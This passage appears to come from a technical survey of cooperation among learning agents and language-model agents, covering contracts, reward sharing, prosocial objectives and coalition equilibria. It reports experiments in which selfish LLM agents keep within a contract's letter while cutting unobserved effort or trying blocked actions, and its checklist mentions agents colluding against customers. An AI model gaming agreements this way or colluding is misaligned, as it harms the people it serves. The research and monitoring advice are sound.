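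Steering is harder in sequential games if the mediator sees only the moves players make, and not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. It can then fail under any fixed limit on the payment per round. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds $T$, steering works again, but the average payment falls only at the rate $T^{-1/8}$, which is still about 0.1 after 100 million rounds. In some games, steering players to a mixed equilibrium also requires the mediator to recommend actions to them.

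### Gifts that nobody has promised

Some researchers let agents give away reward at any time, without promising it beforehand. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that such gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. A gift reduces the giver's own reward, and the giver has no obligation to make it after the other player has cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma, both agents can therefore learn to keep their reward and defect.

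A coordination game already has a good equilibrium, so gifts could help by leading the agents to it. Suppose a hunter receives a gift of 1 each time it hunts stag. If the other hunts stag with probability $p$, its expected payoff from the stag is now $4p + 1$, so it prefers the stag when $p$ is above 1/2 instead of 3/4. Once both agents reliably hunt stag, the gifts can stop and the agents will keep hunting stag. Getting the gifts started is difficult because giving lowers a selfish learner's payoff immediately, while the benefit comes only after the other agent has changed its behaviour.

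### Contracts in reinforcement learning

Christoffersen and colleagues replace gifts with binding contracts. Their agents use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to increase a numerical reward. A contract is a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on their actions and the state of their environment. One agent proposes it, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still take any action, but they cannot avoid the transfers, which are built into their rewards.

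If only one agent can propose a contract, all the agents can observe everything, and transfers can be large enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. A single proposer avoids the competing promises that led to inefficient outcomes for Jackson and Wilkie's players, but also takes the whole gain. In the public-good game, the proposer would get 4, and the other player would get 0, as it would without a contract. If several agents can propose contracts, the outcome can be inefficient again.

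Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five environments. Each contract had a single adjustable number, $\theta$.

| Environment | Why selfish agents do badly | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays more | A defector pays $\theta$ to the others |
| Public goods | The group gets back 1.2 per unit invested, but the investor gets only a share | An agent pays $\theta$ for each unit it does not invest |
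| Harvest | Apples grow faster near other apples, so overpicking slows growth | An agent pays $\theta$ for picking an apple where few are left |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing | The others pay $\theta$ for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Cars that lose 1 per time step block an ambulance that loses 100 | The ambulance pays cars for staying behind it |

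Standard training handled the simple games well but did worse when several agents had to clean the river. An agent cannot tell whether a contract is good until the others have learned how to act under it, and by then the agent may have settled on a poor proposal. The paper addresses this with a training method called MOCA. For about the first nine-tenths of training, the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts. MOCA then freezes their behaviour under each contract, and they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

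In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA nearly always produced at least as much total reward as a single controller trained to run all the agents, and often far more. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate selfish training did best. The grid was large enough for two agents to avoid interfering with each other, so a contract had little to fix. Gifting did worse than contracts in both simple games.

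The controller is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, because the number of joint actions it has to search grows exponentially with the number of agents. Total reward can also be a poor measure of cooperation. In the eight-agent prisoner's dilemma, everyone gets 8 if all cooperate. If only some do, each defector gets 9 and each cooperator gets 0. The total is 64 with eight cooperators and 63 with one.

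### Language models that write their own contracts

Language models can read a contract and reason about it before playing, so they don't need thousands of rounds to learn how it affects their payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-good game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

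Without any help, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about 20 per cent of the time in the public-good game. With contracts, each model proposed a set of payments, the models voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. The table compares contracts with three alternatives. The scores are payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

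| Arrangement | Average over all pairings | After better-scoring models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn more. This drives out the remaining cooperators when there is no contract, but with a contract it drives out the models that handle contracts badly, and almost all the models left cooperate.

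Scores under contracts varied widely between models. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to models that still defected. In the public-good game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, but in the trust game, where the players have different roles, most models' proposals did so only half to two-thirds of the time. Of these arrangements, only contracts failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen to hunt stag together reliably.

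### What a contract cannot see

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that contracts will always leave some gains unrealized if they cannot distinguish all the situations that matter. They call a set of situations incontractible if whoever enforces the contract cannot tell them apart but the best action differs among them. Their main theorem (Theorem 6) is that when such a set exists, selfish players fall short of the best total on average, whatever the contract.

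The theorem follows almost directly from the paper's main assumption that, under every available contract, there are situations, with positive probability, in which no efficient outcome is an equilibrium. This assumption can fail when one party observes something a court cannot verify. Suppose a discharge costs the fish farm 5 when the river is low and nothing when it is high, and always saves the factory 2. A court that cannot verify the water level can only ban the discharge all year or allow it all year. But if the farmer can see the water level, the contract can let the farmer pay 3 to stop the discharge in any given month. The farmer will pay only when the river is low, which is the efficient outcome. Hidden effort is harder to deal with because only the person who gains by hiding it knows about it.

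The paper's remedy is to change what the agents want. A prosocial agent maximises

$$u_i(a) + \lambda W(a),$$

where $W$ is the total payoff and $\lambda \ge 0$ measures how much the agent cares about it. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so a prosocial player cooperates if $\lambda$ is above 1. In the public-good game, the second contributor gives up 2 to raise the total by 1, so $\lambda$ has to be above 2.

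Huang and colleagues prove that any efficient equilibrium among selfish players remains an equilibrium when the players are prosocial (Theorem 8). In games where defecting is always better for the individual, every player does better at the efficient outcome than in any selfish equilibrium (Theorem 9). With a large enough $\lambda$, the efficient outcome is an equilibrium in every situation, provided that any deviation by a single player either lowers the total payoff or leaves it unchanged and lowers that player's own payoff (Theorem 12). The agents must also be able to tell which situation they are in, so prosocial agents reach the efficient outcome by using information that the contract cannot use.

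In a test of this, five language models played versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in which players also chose high or low effort. A contract could depend on whether a player cooperated, but not on effort. Some contracts were plain-language agreements that nobody enforced, while others became computer code that ran automatically. The table gives average scores for the total payoff, where 100 is perfect.

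| Game and contract | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 39 | 87 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, none | 15 | 28 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 17 | 94 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32 | 82 | 98 |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 per cent in the stag hunt, but they lost most of the benefit by choosing low effort. When effort played no role, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank from at least 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

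The right-hand column is less surprising than it looks, since those agents were told to maximise exactly what the researchers measured. The middle column is more informative because an agreement that nobody enforced was enough to bring the average to about 90, even though four of the five models behaved almost entirely selfishly in simple games without a contract. How much a contract achieves seems to depend heavily on the goal the user gave the agent.

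In a second experiment, agents fished from a shared pond for several months. Prosocial instructions raised the total catch by about 120 units and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 units. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 units when the fish reproduced at a known rate, because the agents set limits far below what the pond could sustain. The agents renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which a contract was provably inefficient.

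A single selfish agent can cause a group of otherwise prosocial agents to collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect one another's code or instructions before working together.

### A checklist for contracts between agents

1. List what the enforcer can observe, and make payments depend only on that. If the state of the environment reveals who broke the agreement, as a dirty river might, the contract does not need to track every action.
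2. For anything important that the enforcer cannot observe, look for a party who can and who has no reason to lie, and give that party a choice, like the farmer's option to pay. If there is no such party, the agents' own objectives have to do the work.
3. Decide who moves the money. In a simulation, the program can adjust rewards automatically. Agents that control real funds need an escrow account or similar arrangement that holds enough to cover the largest payment.
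4. If a program turns a written agreement into code, test the code on sample cases before anyone signs. The fishing experiment did not measure how faithfully the code matched the agreements.
5. Decide who may propose contracts and limit how much they can transfer, because a lone proposer can take the whole gain. A tight limit may also rule out the most efficient contract.
6. Keep the terms fixed long enough for the agents to learn them, but schedule dates for renegotiation.
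7. Record each agent's payoff, payments and attempted actions separately, since averages can hide exploitation.

| Pattern in the data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cooperation is high but the total payoff is low | Agents are cutting back on something the contract does not cover |
| One agent earns more than it would if everyone cooperated, and another earns much less | The first is exploiting the second, or the contract favours it |
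| Agents keep trying actions that the contract blocks, as selfish agents did in 28 per cent of fishing rounds | The contract is restraining them, and they may overfish again if enforcement stops |
| An outside payer's average payment does not fall over time | The agents have not settled on the target, or it is not an equilibrium without the payments |
| All the agents gain while a seller or customer loses | The agents are colluding |

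## Shared objectives and teams among learning agents

A merger combines players' control and objectives, but learning agents can combine all or part of their objectives while each still chooses its own actions. They can give one another a share of their rewards, or they can all learn from the same team reward. Alternatively, a single controller can choose every agent's actions.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from the first section respond differently to these arrangements:

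| Arrangement | Who chooses the actions | Mutual defection | Hunting hare together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Each agent | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Each agent hands over more than a third of its reward | Each agent | Removed | Equilibrium |
| Both agents receive half of the total | Each agent | Removed | Equilibrium |
| One controller maximises the total | The controller | Removed | Removed |

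When both hunters are hunting hare and one switches to stag alone, their total reward falls from 6 to 3, so even hunters who split everything equally can get stuck hunting hare. Sharing rewards changes each agent's objective, but the hunters need to switch to stag together.

### How much reward to share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much reward players must share before cooperating becomes each player's best choice whatever the others do. Suppose each of $n$ players keeps a share $s$ of its reward $r_i$ and divides the rest equally among the others. Player $i$ then ends up with

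$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. After sharing, the cost to the cooperator is $s$, and the cooperator gets back $2(1-s)$ of the other player's gain. Cooperating is better if $2(1-s) > s$, so each player can keep anything less than 2/3. If both hand over 40 per cent, the payoffs are:

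| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.2, 2.8 |
| **Defect** | 2.8, 2.2 | 2, 2 |

Each player now gets 0.2 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out.

The public-good game, in which two contributors get 2 each and a lone contributor gets −1 while the other gets 4, needs slightly more sharing. If one player already contributes, the other gives up 2 by contributing too and raises the first player's payoff by 3. If each player keeps a share $s$ of their own payoff, contributing is better when $3(1-s) > 2s$, so each has to hand over more than 40 per cent. Such an agreement also withstands the extra promises that undermined cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model. Once the players share this much, no outcome gives either of them more than 2, and a promise to pay the other player can only reduce what the payer gets.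 But the agreement must be binding, and both players must have signed it first.

Sharing can also work in some stag hunts. In Willis and colleagues' version, a hunter gets 3 from hunting hare alone but only 1 if both hunt hare. A hunter who switches to stag therefore benefits the other even if the hunt fails. Handing over a third of the reward is enough to make hunting stag at least as good as hunting hare.

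### Sharing with the right players

Equal sharing becomes less effective as the group grows. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the others' rewards by 3 in total. With two players, each can keep up to 3/4 of its reward and still have no reason to defect. With $n$ players who each keep a fraction $s$, a cooperator gets back only $(1-s)/(n-1)$ of the others' gains, so the most it can keep is $3/(n+2)$.

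It helps to know who benefits from whose actions. If the players form a ring in which each one's cooperation benefits only the next player, each player can give its whole transfer to the one player whose cooperation it needs, so the share it keeps does not depend on the size of the ring.

| Players | Most each can keep if all share equally | Most each can keep in the ring with targeted transfers |
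|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 75% |

Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which each player affects everyone, but the influence halves with each step of distance. In a very large circle, players need to share only with their two nearest neighbours, and each can keep about 43 per cent. If everyone affects everyone else equally, targeting particular players doesn't help.

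For irregular games, linear programming can find the best transfers. The program maximises the smallest share any player keeps, under constraints ensuring that no player ever gains by defecting. In one three-player example, targeted transfers let each player keep 48.7 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent under equal sharing. But the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players. Solving the program on a laptop took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17.

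Targeted transfers can also determine which player takes which role. In another of Willis and colleagues' games, the total reward is highest when exactly one of three players defects. Equal sharing can make all three such outcomes equilibria, but it gives the players no way to choose between them. Targeted transfers can make one of them dominant, although each player then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

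### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same conflict between individual and group interests differently. They add a fraction $\alpha$ of the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which an outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium. The fraction $\alpha$ plays the same role as the weight $\lambda$ that prosocial agents put on the total payoff in the previous section.

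The selfishness level is what a player gains by deviating from the best outcome, divided by what the group loses. Both are 1 in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, so the level is 1, the same as the threshold for $\lambda$. Each player then weights its own payoff twice as heavily as the other's, which is equivalent to keeping 2/3 of its reward.

The selfishness level is unrelated to the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. The table includes a public good that returns 1.2 units to the group for each unit contributed and the game from the first section in which two players each lose a million dollars for the sake of a cent.

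| Game | Price of anarchy | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.5 | 1 |
| Public good, two players | 1.2 | 2 |
| Public good, eight players | 1.2 | 4.25 |
| A cent against a million dollars | 100 million | 0.00000001 |

The price of anarchy measures how much the players lose, and the selfishness level measures how much they would have to care about one another to avoid that loss.

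Some games have an infinite selfishness level. Suppose three firms in the market from the section on mergers that backfire agree to limit their total output to what a monopoly would produce. Each produces 2 and earns 12. A firm that produces 0.1 more gains 0.39, while the total profit falls by only 0.01, so $\alpha$ must be at least 39 to deter it. Deterring an increase of 0.01 takes an $\alpha$ of at least 399. No finite $\alpha$ deters every small increase, but the agreement holds if the firms pool all their profits and split them equally. If only two of them pooled their profits, they would lose money for the same reason that two merging firms do.

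Apt and Schäfer require only that a best outcome be an equilibrium, so a bad equilibrium can remain. The stag hunt, for example, has a selfishness level of zero because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires cooperating to be dominant.

### Finding the threshold by training

These calculations need a payoff table, which most environments for learning agents don't have. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the threshold by training agents at different levels of sharing. They start with one selfish agent and add other selfish agents until the group is complete. They then reduce the share each agent keeps in steps, with 9,000 episodes of training at each step, and repeat the whole process five times. The estimate is the largest share agents can keep while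 the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total. Starting with selfish agents makes this a demanding test, because the agents have to abandon a bad equilibrium they have already learned.

The table shows the average total reward for seven agents in two environments similar to Harvest and Cleanup from the previous section. In Commons Harvest, a patch never regrows once the agents have picked all of its apples.

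| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | – |
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |
| 18% | – | 4,313 |

The estimated threshold is between 29 and 33 per cent for Commons Harvest and between 25 and 29 per cent for Clean Up. After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and received its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

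When Willis and colleagues trained new groups from agents that had only played alone, the groups that shared only as much reward as necessary did better than those with a full team reward. This is probably because a team reward makes it hard for an agent to tell what its own actions contributed, and the agent may learn to contribute little because it is rewarded for the others' work.

A team reward did not make the agents act as one. In Commons Harvest, a single agent playing alone collected more apples than seven agents with a team reward did together. All seven would have earned more if one had used the solo agent's strategy and the other six had waited in an empty corner. A single controller could have assigned those roles, but separate learners have to discover them by trial and error.

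In a third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total. The environment resembles a social dilemma in that red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everybody. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that trained in the full group from the start missed this because the benefit came much later, so they needed better training rather than different incentives.

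### Agents that adjust their own shares

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent learn how to divide its own loss among the group while it learns to play. An agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its loss. It leaves the division alone while its loss is falling and changes it when its loss rises. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy near the agents' current behaviour. Sharing losses does not change their total, so the method needs no outside money.

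The main example is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Four drivers travel from S to E, either through A or through B. The roads from S to A and from B to E each take 10 minutes times the number of drivers using them, and the other two roads always take 45 minutes each. In equilibrium, two drivers take each route, and every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city adds a road from A to B that takes no time. A driver who switches to the route S–A–B–E needs only 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, but adds 10 minutes to the journey of each driver already on the road from B to E. The others want to switch too, and once all four have switched, each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85. The price of anarchy here is the total journey time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, which is 80/65, or about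 1.23.

One can work out how much equal sharing this network needs. Suppose drivers bear part of one another's travel time, for instance through payments.

| Share of travel time each driver passes on | Drivers who use all of S–A–B–E in equilibrium | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 33% | 4 | 80 minutes |
| Between 33% and 69% | 2 | 67.5 minutes |
| More than 69% | 0 | 65 minutes |

Passing on just over a third of the travel time removes most of the delay. Removing the last 2.5 minutes takes twice as much sharing, because the first driver to take the new road saves 15 minutes and delays the others by only 20 minutes in total.

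In simulations, agents that minimised their own travel time settled at 80 minutes, while agents using D3C came close to the optimum. The D3C agents also had shorter journeys on average in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, agents trained directly on the total reward always ended up with three harvesting and two cleaning, and the cleaners earned nothing. With D3C, the agents took turns, and all of them earned something.

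Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that the total loss is conserved, not that agents will reach the best outcome or want to take part. In a game where players pick up coins and can harm each other by taking the wrong ones, agents using D3C came close to full cooperation on average but sometimes defected again for a while. Developers can also set the shares by hand. OpenAI gradually raised a parameter called "team spirit" while training OpenAI Five, a team of five game-playing agents. This lowered each agent's weight on its own reward from 76 per cent to 20 per cent, an equal split among the five.

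Sharing can only mix the objectives that agents already have. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues adapt D3C to goals other than the total payoff, such as lower carbon emissions or more equal journey times. They prove that agents cannot reach some outcomes unless they may also discard part of their losses. If all the agents have the same objective, sharing has no effect, because any mixture of identical objectives is the same objective.

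### Letting small groups move together

Agents with identical objectives can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium, like the hunters who split everything equally. Suppose two robots both want to maximize the total value of the sites they watch. Robot 1 can watch site A or site B, which are worth 1 each. Robot 2 can watch site A or site C, and C is worth nothing. If robot 1 watches A and robot 2 watches C, the total is 1. It stays at 1 if only robot 1 moves to B, because A is then unwatched, or if only robot 2 moves to A, because robot 1 already watches it. If both moved, the total would be 2.

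*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies $k$-strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of up to $k$ agents can raise the common total $W$ by changing their actions together. When $k = 1$, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when $k = n$, only outcomes that maximize $W$ qualify. An outcome that maximizes $W$ is a $k$-strong equilibrium for every $k$, so an equilibrium always exists when the agents share one objective.

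The $k$-strong price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium total divided by the best possible total. This is the inverse of the earlier ratio, so 1 is now the best value and lower is worse. It cannot fall as $k$ rises, because an equilibrium must then withstand more joint moves. For problems like the robots', where a site counts once however many agents watch it, the guarantee is 1/2 if agents move alone and 1 if all can move together. Ferguson and colleagues use a linear program to calculate the exact guarantee for every $k$ in between, and plot it for 20 agents.

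Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues' *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023) contains a more general argument. Take an equilibrium $a$ and a best outcome $a^*$, and let a group of some size up to $k$ switch to its part of $a^*$. The total cannot rise, since $a$ is an equilibrium. Now average the new total over all groups of that size. If this average is always at least $\lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a)$, for numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that depend on the game and the group size, then

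$$W(a) \ge \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{W(a)}{W(a^*)} \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}.$$

Larger groups have more moves to consider. With 20 agents and two actions each, there are 40 combinations of an agent and an action. Allowing groups of up to two agents raises this to 800 combinations of a group and a joint action, and allowing groups of up to three raises it to 9,920.

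Changing the agents' objective can also improve the guarantee. With 20 agents that move alone, the best design raises the guarantee from 50 to about 63 per cent. Suppose the robots count a second robot at the same site as worth 0.4, although it adds nothing to the designer's objective. Robot 2 then moves to A, which raises the robots' artificial total from 1 to 1.4. Robot 1 can now leave for B, which raises the total to 2. The changed objective lets the robots reach the best outcome by moving one at a time.

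If the agents have different objectives, letting groups change strategy together may leave no stable outcome. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, prove that strong equilibria reach at least half the best possible total in a broad class of games where each player gets at least what they add to the total. The bound doesn't apply to games with no strong equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

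Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, look instead for a plan that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any group can get by deviating. Such a plan always exists. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, one such plan is to let a coin toss decide whether both players cooperate or both defect. A player who always defects gains 1 half the time, and a pair that always cooperates gains 1 each half the time, so the largest average gain is 0.5. No plan makes this lower, so even the most stable plan needs something else to stop players from deviating.

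### Teams whose members want different things

A designer may be tempted to avoid this difficulty by treating the team as one player with an average objective. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, shows how this can fail. Zhang studies teams that face a common adversary, such as countries that work together on climate change but have different interests. In the main example, the adversary always prefers the same action, which leaves the two team members in a game of chicken:

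| | Hold back | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both members cared about the team's average payoff, each would hold back regardless of what the other did, and they would get 6 each. But their real payoffs have not changed, so a member who expects the other to hold back expects to get 7 instead of 6 by daring. If one member dares, the team's total falls from 12 to 9, and if both do, it falls to 0.

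Zhang calls the resulting loss the price of ignoring heterogeneity and proves that it has no upper limit. The measure assumes that everyone who could gain by deviating does so at once, which is the worst case in this example. It is also a difference between two payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 10 makes it 10 times as large. More importantly, neither member has a reason to follow the plan that is best under the average objective.

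A mediator can help even if the members' payoffs cannot change. In Zhang's solution, the mediator privately tells each member what to do. Half the time, it tells both to hold back. The rest of the time, it tells one, chosen at random, to dare and the other to hold back. A member told to hold back knows that the other will do the same with probability 2/3. Holding back gives 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 on average, and daring gives 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so the member has no reason to disobey. The team gets 10.5 on average.

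Sharing rewards would work better. A member who dares while the other holds back gains 1 and reduces the other's reward by 4, so holding back becomes dominant if each member gives the other slightly more than a fifth of its reward.

| Arrangement | What changes | Team's total |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree to maximise the average | Nothing | 12 if both comply, 9 if one dares, 0 if both do |
| A mediator gives private instructions | What members know | 10.5 on average |
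| Each member hands over a quarter of its reward | Incentives | 12 |
| One controller acts for both | Control | 12 |

Agents that share an objective on paper are merged only if their incentives or their control over actions change. Reward sharing changes their incentives, but they have to agree to it. Willis and colleagues point out that in the game of chicken, a player who is confident that the other will hold back anyway has no reason to agree.

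The designer of software agents also has to consider who owns them. Training two agents on the team's total payoff changes what they pursue. But if each agent has its own user, and the users keep the original payoffs, either user can gain by replacing a cooperative agent with one that dares, so the agreement to share rewards has to bind the users too.
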